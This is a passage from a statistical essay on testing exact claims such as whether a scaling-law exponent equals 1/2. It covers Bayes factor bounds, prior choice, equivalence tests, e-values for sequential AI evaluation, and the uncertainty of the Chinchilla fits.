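| Symmetric around θ₀ | 22.7% | 6.8% | 3.4 |
| Symmetric, never rising away from θ₀ | 29.0% | 10.9% | 2.4 |
| Bell curves centred on θ₀ | 32.1% | 13.3% | 2.1 |

Berger and Sellke consider the third class "objective" because it doesn't favour any particular alternative value. Under slabs in this class, a result with p = 0.05 leaves the claim with a probability of at least about 0.3, though many readers would take that result to mean the claim is almost certainly false.

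Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, found a bound that needs only the p-value. If the claim is true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so p has a density of 1. If the claim is false, small p-values should be more common. They represent this with densities of the form ξp^(ξ−1), where ξ lies between 0 and 1 and smaller values pile up more p-values near zero. For an observed p, this density is highest at ξ = −1/ln p. Dividing 1 by that maximum gives

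$$BF_{01}\ \ge\ -e\,p\ln p\qquad\text{for } p<1/e$$

At p = 0.05 the bound is 0.41, so BF10 is at most about 2.5. At p = 0.01 it is at most 8, and at p = 0.001 about 53.

The result can also be explained without Bayesian language. If many drugs are tested and half have a negligible effect, at least 23% of the tests with a p-value close to 0.05 will involve one of those ineffective drugs, and typically close to half will. Even if the true effects have the size that makes such p-values most common, a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 is only 3.7 times as likely for a drug that works as for one that doesn't.

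The limit of 2.5 depends on the assumed family of densities, and other slabs in the table allow up to 6.8. For example, if the alternative is a rival theory that predicted exactly the observed value, a result with p = 0.05 would favour the rival by 6.8 to 1. These bounds apply to two-sided tests of exact claims. For one-sided claims, p-values and posterior probabilities can agree closely.

The bounds limit the evidence against the claim but not the evidence for it, because a wider slab can always raise BF01. Someone who wants to assert that an exponent equals 1/3 therefore still has to defend a choice of slab.

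### What the default slabs assume

Many researchers avoid choosing a slab by using a default. A common one is hidden inside the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which is a score for comparing models:

$$BIC = m\ln n-2\ln\hat L$$

Here m is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of data points and L̂ is the highest likelihood the model reaches. Lower scores are better. Let BIC0 be the score with the exponent fixed at the claimed value and BIC1 the score with the exponent free. Then

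$$BF_{01}\approx \exp\!\left(\frac{BIC_1-BIC_0}{2}\right)$$

Freeing the exponent adds one parameter, which carries a penalty of ln n, and improves the fit by about z². The right-hand side is therefore √n × exp(−z²/2). Matching this to the earlier approximation gives t/s = √n. Since s is roughly the error a single data point would leave, divided by √n, the slab's width t is roughly that single-point error. Statisticians call this a unit-information prior because it carries about as much information as one observation.

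With z = 2, BIC counts against the claim up to 54 data points and favours it from 55 onwards. This is a problem for scaling laws, where the right n is often unclear. Counting ten checkpoints from each training run as separate data points multiplies BF01 by √10, or about 3.2, even if z and s stay the same.

The implied slab can also be implausible. With Besiroglu and colleagues' 240 runs and a standard error of about 0.02, the slab's width t would be 0.31. A slab that wide, centered on 1/3, gives a 14% chance that the exponent is negative, which would mean that larger models perform worse.

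Statistical packages for psychologists often use the heavy-tailed Cauchy slab, which puts half of its probability within one scale unit of the claimed value. The usual default scale is 0.707 times the standard deviation of a single observation. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, shows how arbitrary the choice of scale can be. With z = 2 and 50 observations, a scale of 0.6 gives a BF01 of about 0.9, the default gives 1.00 and a scale of 1 gives 1.3. Psychologists may have some idea of how large effects usually are in these units, but it's unclear why an exponent's deviation from 1/3 should be related to the scatter of individual training runs.

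Bell-curve and Cauchy slabs are both highest at the claimed value, θ₀, so they put much of the alternative's probability on values almost indistinguishable from the claim. *A unified Bayesian framework for interval hypothesis testing in clinical trials* (2024) criticises such slabs for this reason. In 2010, Johnson and Rossell proposed slabs that fall to zero at θ₀, which they call non-local priors. The simplest is a bell curve multiplied by (θ − θ₀)², which has a peak on either side of θ₀.

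Evidence for a true claim accumulates much faster with non-local slabs. According to *Bayes factor functions for testing partial correlation coefficients* (2025), it grows in proportion to √n for ordinary slabs and to n^1.5 for the simplest non-local ones. A hundred times more data would multiply the typical evidence by 1,000 instead of 10. But using non-local slabs requires the strong assumption that a false claim is wrong by a noticeable amount. That assumption may suit a comparison with a theory that predicts a clearly different exponent, but not a test of a claim that could easily be slightly wrong.

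A slab can also be based on earlier measurements of the same quantity. If previous studies found values that typically differ from 1/2 by 0.05, a t of about 0.05 is a natural starting point, preferably after subtracting the spread due to measurement error. The earlier studies must not share data with the new one. A more cautious version mixes a component based on the earlier results with a vaguer one, in case the earlier results are misleading. *Mixture priors for replication studies* (2024) notes that such mixtures have not yet been fully investigated for use with Bayes factors.

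Setting a slab from published values of a still requires judgement. The typical distance from 1/2 (the root mean square) is 0.12 for Hoffmann and colleagues' three estimates and the earlier value of 0.74 that they disputed, but 0.024 without the 0.74. Hoffmann and colleagues thought the earlier value was mistaken, but someone setting a slab has to consider that the next measurement could be mistaken in the same way.

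As an illustration, here is the invented estimate of 0.52 with s = 0.01 under each of these slabs:

| Slab | If a isn't 1/2, how far off is it? | BF01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIC, 50 data points | Typically 0.07 | 0.96 |
| BIC, 240 data points | Typically 0.15 | 2.1 |
| Cauchy, scale 0.1 | Half the time within 0.1, occasionally very far | 1.8 |
| Non-local, peaks at 0.4 and 0.6 | Usually around 0.1, almost never close to zero | 10.4 |
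| Earlier measurements, all four | Typically 0.12 | 1.7 |
| Earlier measurements, without 0.74 | Typically 0.024 | 0.47 |

Under the non-local slab, a result that is "significantly different from 1/2" supports 1/2 by 10 to 1. Any report of that ratio should also state that it assumes this slab.

### Reporting the result

Since no default prior suits every problem, Berger and Sellke suggest reporting the Bayes factor for a wide range of priors, so that readers can pick their own and see how much the choice matters. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) likewise recommends a curve of Bayes factors instead of a single value. This is easy to do for an exact claim about an exponent.

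The researcher should fix the slab before looking at the new data and explain how they chose its width. It helps to name a main value of t and the smallest and largest values a reasonable colleague might defend. For the exponent a, the main value might be 0.1, with a range from 0.05 to 0.2. Choosing t after seeing the data, to minimize the data's support for the claim, gives one of Berger and Sellke's bounds, which is useful but isn't a test.

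The next step is to plot BF01 against t, on logarithmic axes and well beyond the defended range. Here are points from three such curves, again as an illustration, all with s = 0.01 and a bell-curve slab around 1/2:

| t | Estimate 0.505 (z = 0.5) | Estimate 0.52 (z = 2) | Estimate 0.53 (z = 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.061 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.067 |
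| 0.1 | 8.9 | 1.4 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 2.7 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 6.8 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 88 | 14 | 1.1 |

The researcher should then state where the verdict flips. Lovric proves that if z is beyond 1 in either direction, the curve falls from 1 to a minimum and then rises, crossing 1 at exactly one width. With k = t²/s², the crossing satisfies

$$(1+k)\ln(1+k)=z^2k$$

For z = 2, the solution is k = 49.4, so the result changes from opposing the claim to favouring it when the slab is about seven standard errors wide. For z = 3, the change happens at about 90 standard errors. In the table, these widths are 0.07 and 0.90. If the estimate is within one standard error of the claimed value, the result favours the claim at every width, though only barely when the slab is narrow.

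Lovric considers the flip a serious objection to Bayes factors, because two people with the same data can reach opposite conclusions. But near the flip, the evidence is weak for both of them. In his main example, the Bayes factors are 0.83 and 1.47. On a widely used scale by Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery, evidence weaker than 3 to 1 is "not worth more than a bare mention". The flip is a problem for researchers who report only whether the Bayes factor is above or below 1.

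Both the direction and the size of the Bayes factor matter over the defended range. As t increases from 0.05 to 0.2, the support that an estimate of 0.505 gives the claim rises from 4.5 to 1 to 18 to 1. Over the same range, the evidence against the claim from an estimate of 0.53 falls from 15 to 1 to 4.4 to 1. For an estimate of 0.52, the evidence changes direction at t = 0.07 and is weak throughout the range, so the experiment hasn't settled the matter.

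Some studies already report a simple version of this check. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared how 815 readers responded to descriptions of AI with and without human-like language. When they pooled the two technologies they studied, most of their Bayes factors favoured "no effect". They also analysed each technology separately, and got generally consistent results when they repeated that analysis with slabs half as wide and 1.5 times as wide.

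This is better than reporting a single width, but it covers only a threefold range of widths. With a bell-curve slab, going from the narrowest to the widest can raise BF01 by at most a factor of three. A reader who expected effects ten times smaller than Hou and colleagues did would need to see the rest of the curve. Publishing the estimate and its standard error with the plot lets that reader calculate it.

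## What can be tested without giving probability to a point?

Researchers can test a claim like "the exponent a equals 1/2" without defending a slab (a prior spread over the other values of a), but they have to change the question slightly. The simplest change is to decide how far from 1/2 would be too far, and then test whether a is closer than that.

### Equivalence tests

The margin, written Δ, is the largest difference the researcher would still call negligible. Unlike an ordinary test, an equivalence test assumes that the true value is at least Δ away from θ₀ and looks for evidence against that. Since the value could be too low or too high, the test has two parts, and the estimate x has to pass both:

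$$\frac{x-(\theta_0-\Delta)}{s}>1.645\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{(\theta_0+\Delta)-x}{s}>1.645$$

The first part rules out values of θ₀ − Δ or less, and the second rules out values of θ₀ + Δ or more. Each is a one-sided test at the 5% level, so statisticians call the procedure "two one-sided tests", or TOST. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval, x ± 1.645s, must lie entirely between θ₀ − Δ and θ₀ + Δ. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on one side. The overall risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, since the true value can't be too low and too high at once. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends the stricter 95% interval, which cuts the maximum risk to 2.5%.

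Suppose the margin Δ is 0.03. The invented estimate of 0.51 with s = 0.01 passes because its 90% interval, 0.494 to 0.526, lies inside 0.47 to 0.53. The imprecise laboratory's estimate of 0.45 with s = 0.15 was "not significantly different from 1/2", but it fails because its interval is 0.20 to 0.70. Even an estimate of exactly 1/2 fails if s is more than about 0.6 times the margin. An experiment needs a standard error of about a third of the margin to have an 80% chance of passing when the claim is exactly true.

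Failing the test doesn't show that the difference is larger than Δ, because the data may be too imprecise. Passing it also doesn't favour 1/2 over other values inside the margin, so the test can't support a theory that predicts 0.50 over a rival that predicts 0.51.

If only one direction matters, the researcher can run just one of the two parts. This is a non-inferiority test, and it suits claims such as "the cheaper method is no more than 2% worse".

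### Significant and equivalent at once

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, used equivalence tests to study scaffolds, the software that developers wrap around a model to organise its work. Six models answered questions from four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold lets the model reason in steps and call simple tools; the multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer; and the map-reduce scaffold has the model split the question into parts, answer them separately and combine the results. Gringras registered an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points in advance and scored 60,112 responses.

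Across all benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct and 75.0% under the multi-agent scaffold. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.017 after adjusting for multiple comparisons), yet both scaffolds were also equivalent to direct answers. Both results can hold because the significance test checks whether the difference is zero, while the equivalence test checks whether it is smaller than 2 points. The study was large enough to detect a drop of about 0.8 points and to show that it was smaller than 2.

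All four combinations of verdicts occur in Gringras's results:

| Comparison with direct answers | 90% interval, in points | Significantly different? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-agent, all benchmarks | −1.37 to −0.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Map-reduce, truthfulness | −20.54 to −18.14 | Yes | No |
| ReAct, sycophancy | −1.13 to +1.70 | No | Yes |
| Map-reduce, sycophancy | −1.54 to +2.07 | No | No |

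Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's opinions. The last row is inconclusive, and a researcher who ran only a significance test might have reported it as "no effect".

Large effects in opposite directions can average to nearly zero, so the two pooled equivalence results need careful interpretation. Only 4 of the 12 comparisons on individual benchmarks were equivalent. The multi-agent scaffold lowered the score on the bias benchmark by 7.6 points and raised it on the truthfulness benchmark by 4.1. Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score across models, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The pooled results therefore hold for this mix of benchmarks and models, but they aren't a reliable guide to how a scaffold will affect one model used for one purpose.

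For that mix, though, the evidence for equivalence is more robust than the evidence for a difference. Gringras also calculated wider intervals without accounting for the same questions appearing in every condition. The 90% intervals for ReAct and multi-agent still lie within 2 points, but the 95% intervals now include zero.

### Where does the margin come from?

A critic can object that the margin Δ is as arbitrary as a slab width. With a margin of 1 point instead of 2, neither pooled result would have passed. A researcher who picks Δ after seeing the data can make it wide enough for almost any result to pass as equivalent.

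But the margin is part of the claim. "Equal within 2 points" and "equal within 1 point" are different claims, and a reader can check both against the same published interval. Changing the slab width leaves the claim the same but changes how strongly the data support it.

A margin can also come from a decision. Gringras chose 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect whether someone deploys a model. Krishnamachari recommends tying the margin to something substantive, such as a service agreement, an energy budget or a known level of noise. Choosing the margin still takes some judgement, because a 2-point drop doubles the unsafe responses of a model that is safe 98% of the time, but only raises them from 30% to 32% for a model that is safe 70% of the time. A physicist who wants to know whether an exponent is 1/3 may have no decision to make. The margin then has to come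 from the theory, for example from the size of its approximations or the distance to a rival theory's prediction.

For a developer, the decision usually depends on a forecast of the loss, so a tolerable error in the loss can be converted into a margin for the exponent. Suppose the developer has trained models of around N₀ parameters and wants to use a published exponent α₀ to forecast the loss at N₁ parameters. Let r = N₁/N₀, and let P be the parameter term that α₀ predicts at N₁. If the true exponent is lower than α₀ by δ, the term will actually be P × r^δ, so the forecast is too low by P(r^δ − 1). Setting this equal to the largest tolerable error, ε, and solving for δ gives the margin:

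$$\Delta=\frac{\ln(1+\varepsilon/P)}{\ln r}$$

(An exponent that is higher than α₀ by the same amount causes a slightly smaller error, so this margin is safe in both directions.)

For example, with Besiroglu and colleagues' values, N₀ = 1 billion parameters and N₁ = 70 billion, the parameter term at the target is 0.0815. If the developer can tolerate an error of 0.01, or half a percent of the total loss, the margin for α is 0.027. Their standard error for α was about 0.02, which gives a 90% interval that extends 0.033 each way, so no estimate could pass at that precision. An 80% chance of passing would require a standard error of about 0.009, and therefore four or five times as many runs if the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs.

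The calculation assumes that the small models determine the size of the parameter term at N₀. Holding the coefficient A fixed instead would be a mistake, because a change of 0.027 in the exponent would then alter the term at 1 billion parameters by a factor of 1.75, which the developer's own runs would rule out. The calculation also assigns the whole tolerance to errors in α, although errors in β and E affect the forecast too.

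The margin depends on whether the tolerance is absolute or proportional. If the developer can tolerate a 5% error in the parameter term, the margin is 0.011 for a seventyfold extrapolation and 0.0055 for a 7,000-fold one. But with an absolute tolerance of 0.01, the margin for the longer extrapolation is 0.054, because the parameter term is then so small that even a large proportional error in it hardly affects the loss.

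*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) proposes using equivalence margins to test whether two learning systems have the same exponent, and leaving the comparison unclassified if the interval is too wide. The paper doesn't give a number for the margin, but a calculation like the one above could supply it.

### Testing with a continuous prior

Bayesians can also use a margin, by calculating the posterior probability that the true value lies between θ₀ − Δ and θ₀ + Δ, a range they call the region of practical equivalence. Because the region has a width, an ordinary continuous prior gives it a nonzero probability. A common rule is to accept the claim if the 95% posterior interval lies entirely inside the region, reject it if the interval lies entirely outside, and otherwise leave the question open.

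For the estimate of 0.51 with s = 0.01 and a margin of 0.03, a bell-curve prior with t = 0.1 gives a 97.8% probability that a is within 0.03 of 1/2. Doubling t to 0.2 leaves this probability at 97.8% but doubles the Bayes factor for exactly 1/2 from 6.1 to about 12. With a nearly flat prior, checking whether the 90% posterior interval is inside the region is essentially the same as TOST.

The choice of prior still matters, however. The wider prior gives the region a probability of 12% before the data, compared with 24% for the narrower one. The Bayes factor for the region, which is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, therefore again roughly doubles under the wider prior, from about 146 to 321. The posterior probability is stable because precise data overwhelm any smooth prior, but a prior with a spike at 1/2 would give a different answer.

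The full Bayesian significance test, which Carlos Pereira and Julio Stern introduced in 1999, uses a continuous prior and no margin. Kelter (2021), in *On the Measure-Theoretic Premises of Bayes Factor and Full Bayesian Significance Tests*, describes the procedure. The researcher finds the height of the posterior at the claimed value and then adds up the posterior probability of all values where the curve is higher. If these values hold most of the probability, the claimed value is in a poorly supported region, and the test rejects it. (A more general version first divides the posterior by a reference curve, such as the prior.)

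With the estimate of 0.52, s = 0.01 and a flat prior, the posterior is higher than at 1/2 for every value between 0.50 and 0.54, and those values have a total probability of 95.4%. The remaining 4.6% counts in favour of the claim and is exactly the p-value. Alexander Ly and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers criticise the test for this resemblance. Kelter replies that the agreement is exact only in special cases, and that the proof for large samples assumes the exact claim is true, which has probability zero under a continuous prior. This reply seems weak when there is only one unknown. The numbers agree in this example because the posterior is a bell curve of width s around the estimate, and it would have that shape even if a were not exactly 1/2.

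With several unknown parameters, the test differs from a p-value, but not in a helpful way. Suppose we test a claimed value of α in Hoffmann and colleagues' five-parameter scaling law, and the estimate is two standard errors away from it. Kelter's approximate formula relating the two measures then gives about 0.55 in favour of the claim, compared with a p-value of 0.046. A fixed cut-off such as 5% therefore means something different in a model with more parameters. Like a p-value, the test can reject an exact claim but cannot confirm it. Kelter suggests that interval hypotheses may suit researchers who doubt that an exact value is realistic.

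### Held-out prediction

A researcher can also test a claimed exponent by comparing predictions, which requires neither a prior nor a margin. The researcher fits two versions of the scaling law to some of the training runs, one with the exponent fixed at the claimed value and one with it free, and checks which better predicts the remaining runs. If the law is meant for extrapolation, the held-out runs should be the largest. Wang proposes comparing shared and separate exponents in this way.

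This comparison shows which version predicts better with the available data, which is often what a developer wants to know, but it's a poor guide to whether the claim is true. Suppose the true value of a is 0.51. The version that fixes a at 1/2 is always wrong by 0.01, while the version that estimates a from the data is typically wrong by about s. If s is above 0.01, as it may be when there are few data, the false claim will tend to predict better.

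With plenty of data, the opposite mistake becomes more of a concern. Suppose a is exactly 1/2, and the researcher fits both versions to half of the data and tests them on the other half. In a simple model with constant noise, the free version predicts better whenever the second half's estimate is closer to the first half's estimate than to 1/2. If the two halves are equally precise, this happens 35% of the time, whether each contains ten runs or ten thousand. More data reduce the error that the unnecessary parameter adds, but not how often the free version predicts better. BIC avoids this problem because its penalty grows with the number of data points. Real training runs also depart slightly from any formula, and with a large enough dataset, a flexible model will score better by fitting those departures, even if the exponent is right.

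### Testing while the results come in

Equivalence tests and p-values normally require the researcher to decide in advance how much data to collect. Evaluators of AI models often test one checkpoint after another during training instead, and stop when something interesting appears or the money runs out. Testing the accumulated data at the 5% level after each of five equal batches raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking the p-value indefinitely is certain to reject a true claim eventually.

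E-values solve this problem. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim is true. (The full Bayesian significance test produces an unrelated number with the same name.) *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as the winnings of someone who bets against the claim in a game that is fair if the claim is true. A gambler who starts with 1 unit and can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units in such a game. So the evaluator can check the e-value after every result, stop at any time, and reject the claim if the e-value has reached 20.

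Here is an invented example. The claim is that a model succeeds on at most 10% of a certain type of task, and the evaluator bets that the true rate is 30%. Each success multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each failure multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. At a true rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1, so the bet is fair. The evaluator gives each checkpoint ten new tasks:

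| Checkpoint | Successes out of 10 | Multiplier | E-value so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.21 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.65 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.65 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.65 | 37.8 |

After the fifth checkpoint, the evaluator can reject the claim that the success rate was at most 10% throughout. The freedom to stop at any time makes the guarantee weaker. If the evaluator had planned exactly 50 tasks from the start, 12 successes would have given a p-value of about 0.003, whereas an e-value of 37.8 only guarantees an error rate of at most 1/37.8, or about 0.026.

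The tasks have to be new at each checkpoint. If every checkpoint gets the same ten tasks, a success at one makes a success at the next more likely, and the bet is no longer fair. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether models that process images understand financial charts, has a similar problem because its questions come in related groups. To avoid this, it bets on independent groups instead of single questions.

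A low e-value isn't evidence for the claim. If the model's true success rate were 15%, the claim would be false, but a bet on 30% would still lose money in the long run. The evaluator can guard against this by splitting the stake between several rates, because, as *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) notes, the average of two e-values is also an e-value. The stake may also almost vanish if a model fails at early checkpoints for a long time before it acquires an ability. Zhou and colleagues include versions of their test that allow for a change part-way through.

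Their paper applies e-values to audits in which a person looks for weaknesses in an AI system and chooses each new case based on earlier results. The claim being tested is that the system meets a minimum standard on every sizeable group of inputs. The method sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. A second e-value tests the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will find a weakness. Rejecting this hypothesis shows only that the system passed this particular audit, unless the auditor is good enough to find any weakness that exists.

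*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-values to estimate a model's score on a large pool of questions. It tests every possible score, and those it hasn't rejected form a confidence interval that remains valid whenever the evaluator stops. By choosing informative questions and using a cheaper model to predict the results of the others, it needed 54–62% fewer evaluated questions than the comparison methods to reach the desired precision. An evaluator could also continue until the interval lies inside a margin fixed in advance, which would be an equivalence test without a fixed sample size.

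A researcher can also use a slab to build an e-value. For an exact claim with no other unknowns, BF10 is an e-value if the researcher chose the slab beforehand, because its expected value is then 1 when the claim is true. The slab describes how the researcher spreads the bets. If it is badly chosen, BF10 may take a long time to reach 20, or never reach it, but the chance of wrongly rejecting the claim is still at most 5%. This guarantee doesn't extend to a BF01 that supports the claim.

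## How uncertain is a fitted scaling exponent?

Equivalence tests and Bayes factors both take the standard error s as given. If s is much too small, a true claim about an exponent can look clearly false. Many fits are reported without s. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that most methods for extrapolating scaling laws give a single best estimate with no measure of uncertainty.

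### The Chinchilla intervals

The best-documented mistake concerns the exponent a, which sets how fast model size should grow with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it in three ways. First, they trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four lengths of training, and found which size had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 amounts of compute. This gave a = 0.50, with an 80% interval of 0.488 to 0.502. Second, they trained models of many sizes on each of nine compute budgets and found the best size for each, which gave 0.49. The results for one budget are called an isoFLOP profile, because every model in it uses the same number of floating-point operations (FLOPs). Third, they fitted their five-parameter formula directly to the final losses, which gave 0.46, with an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455.

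The interval from the direct fit looks wrong even without new data. It is far from another interval for the same quantity, 0.488 to 0.502. It also excludes the fit's estimate of a = 0.4565, which follows from the unrounded exponents in the paper's source files.

Besiroglu and colleagues repeated the direct fit on 240 of the runs and got a = 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018. Their 80% interval is about 0.05 wide, fifty times as wide as the original. A standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so narrowing the interval to 0.001 would take 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had between 400 and 500.

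One of the original paper's lead authors later explained that the fitting program had stopped too early. A fitting program adjusts the parameters until further changes hardly reduce the total error. This one averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. It also stopped early in every bootstrap refit, so the parameters barely moved from their starting values and the refits all gave nearly the same answer.

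Besiroglu and colleagues had to read the losses from the colours of dots in a figure, with a precision of only about 0.01, so reading errors could have affected their fit. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, used software that reads the coordinates stored in a figure's file, typically to three or four significant figures. They recovered 115 runs from the isoFLOP figure, refitted the formula and got a ≈ 0.50 with an interval about 0.045 wide. They also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every bootstrap refit from the finished fit. The runs are Hoffmann and colleagues' own, so this is a check on the reading of the figures and on the statistics, not a new experiment.

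### Is α equal to β?

The exponents α and β are equal exactly when a = 1/2, so these estimates can also be used to test whether loss falls equally fast with parameters and with data. The table below gives illustrative Bayes factors for a = 1/2 with two slab widths. If α + β is about 0.7, a slab width of t = 0.05 means assuming that unequal exponents typically differ by about 0.07.

| Direct fit | Estimate of a | s | z | BF01, t = 0.05 | BF01, t = 0.1 |
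| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, reported interval | 0.455 | 0.0004 | −115 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| Original, with the replication's s | 0.455 | 0.018 | −2.5 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Replication | 0.5126 | 0.018 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Re-extraction, if the interval is 80% | 0.50 | 0.0176 | 0 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Re-extraction, if the interval is 95% | 0.50 | 0.0115 | 0 | 4.5 | 8.8 |

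The original interval decisively rejects equality. With a realistic standard error, the same estimate would count against equality by only about 5 to 1, and the corrected estimates favour equality. Sun and Xiao's interval is more likely an 80% interval, because they followed the original bootstrap protocol and their interval is about as wide as the replication's 80% interval. If so, their result supports equality by 3 to 1 with the narrower slab, which would raise the probability of equality from 50% to 75%. Multiplying this ratio by the replication's 2.4 would overstate the support for equality, because the two fits use largely the same experiments.

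With s = 0.018 and t = 0.05, BF01 can't exceed 3 even if the estimate is exactly 1/2. A Bayes factor of 10 would require a standard error of 0.005, which would take about thirteen times as many runs, or 3,100.

The data are precise enough to answer less demanding questions. The replication's 90% interval is 0.483 to 0.542, which passes an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05 but not one with a margin of 0.03. The older recommendation of 0.74 is more than twelve standard errors from the replication's estimate.

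### Why exponents are hard to pin down

Part of the difficulty is that A and α can compensate for each other. If α rises by 0.02 and A rises by about 50%, the parameter term stays the same at a billion parameters and changes by less than 5% at 100 million or 10 billion. Replacing A with the size of the term at a billion parameters gives a coefficient with a much smaller error but doesn't make α any more certain.

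The irreducible loss E causes more trouble. The replication and the original fit have similar parameter terms but very different values of β and E. As an illustration, here is the data term plus E under each fit:

| Training tokens | Replication (β = 0.366, E = 1.817) | Original (β = 0.285, E = 1.693) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 billion | 2.276 | 2.275 |
| 100 billion | 2.015 | 1.995 |
| 1 trillion | 1.902 | 1.850 |

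At 10 billion tokens, the two fits are practically identical. Long training runs are needed to separate them, and those are the expensive ones.

An error in E changes the fitted exponent. Suppose the reducible loss falls from 0.60 to 0.20 over some range of model sizes, and the true exponent is 0.35. If a researcher overestimates E by 0.03, which is one standard error in the replication, the reducible loss will appear to fall from 0.57 to 0.17. That is a larger proportional drop, so the fitted exponent will be 0.385.

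Because the parameters compensate for each other, comparing them one at a time can hide a large disagreement. Besiroglu and colleagues found no significant difference from the original values for A, B or α alone. When they tested all five parameters together and accounted for the correlations between their errors, the p-value was below 10^−48.

These trade-offs also make the best fit hard to find numerically. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures this difficulty with the condition number, which compares how sharply the fitting error rises in the steepest and flattest directions. In one five-parameter example it was about 3.5 × 10^11, and the flattest directions were almost entirely changes in A and B. The paper's remedy is to search only over α and β, since ordinary least squares gives the best A, B and E exactly once those two exponents are fixed.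 This reduces the condition number to about 11. The best fit is then much easier to find, but the data contain no more information about the exponents than before.

### How many runs does a test need?

The simplest case is a power law with one term and a known E. After subtracting E from the loss and taking natural logarithms, the points should lie on a straight line whose slope is minus the exponent. The standard error of the slope is

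$$s=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}\times SD(\log x)}$$

where σ is the typical scatter of the points around the line, n is the number of independent runs, and SD(log x) is the standard deviation of the logarithm of model size, data or compute. Doubling the spread of log sizes is therefore worth as much as quadrupling the number of runs.

Suppose a laboratory wants s = 0.005 for an exponent. With t = 0.05, BF01 could then reach 10, and an equivalence test with a margin of 0.015 would have about an 80% chance of passing if the claim were exactly true. Czech and colleagues used noise levels of 0.01 to 0.05 in the loss, based on the scatter in real isoFLOP experiments. For a reducible loss of about 0.4, this corresponds to a σ of 0.025 to 0.125. If the model sizes are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, the formula gives these numbers of runs:

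| Noise in the loss | Tenfold range of sizes | Hundredfold range | Thousandfold range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 57 | 15 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 1,415 | 354 | 158 |

These numbers are minimums. If E is unknown and has to be estimated from the same runs, the standard error for a hundredfold range and an exponent of about 0.35 is 4.6 times as large, and the number of runs needed rises from 15 to about 300. A wider range of sizes then helps even more, because it shows where the curve begins to flatten. Widening the range from a hundredfold to ten-thousandfold, with the same number of runs, would cut the standard error to about a quarter.

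Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has a second power-law term. For 240 runs over their range of model sizes, the simple formula gives a standard error for α of between 0.001 and 0.005, but the bootstrap gave about 0.02. A laboratory that plans its experiment with the simple formula could therefore do far too few runs. It would be safer to simulate data from the full formula, fit them and see how much the exponents vary.

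### Runs with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters

The choice of runs matters as much as their number. Developers often train models of different sizes at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, such as 20 to 1. If D = kN, the formula becomes

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{Bk^{-\beta}}{N^{\beta}}+E$$

Both terms now depend only on N, so we can't tell from the losses which term belongs to parameters and which to data. Once A and B are adjusted, an α of 0.35 with a β of 0.45 gives exactly the same losses as an α of 0.45 with a β of 0.35, but the exponent a is 0.56 in the first case and 0.44 in the second. More runs at that ratio, or more precise ones, would not distinguish the two cases.

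If α and β are close, you can't even tell from the runs that there are two exponents. Suppose the two terms are equally large in the middle of a hundredfold range of sizes, and the exponents differ by 0.06. The reducible loss then departs from a single power law by only about 0.2% at the ends of the range, which is well below the noise.

Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that when all runs use the same tokens-per-parameter ratio, the condition number for estimating A and B grows as 1/(α − β)², so halving the gap between the exponents quadruples it. Their proof of this rate covers only those two coefficients. When they let all five parameters vary, their numerical results showed growth with the sixth power of 1/(α − β). This is a particular problem for testing whether α = β, because the data become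 less informative the closer the claim is to being true.

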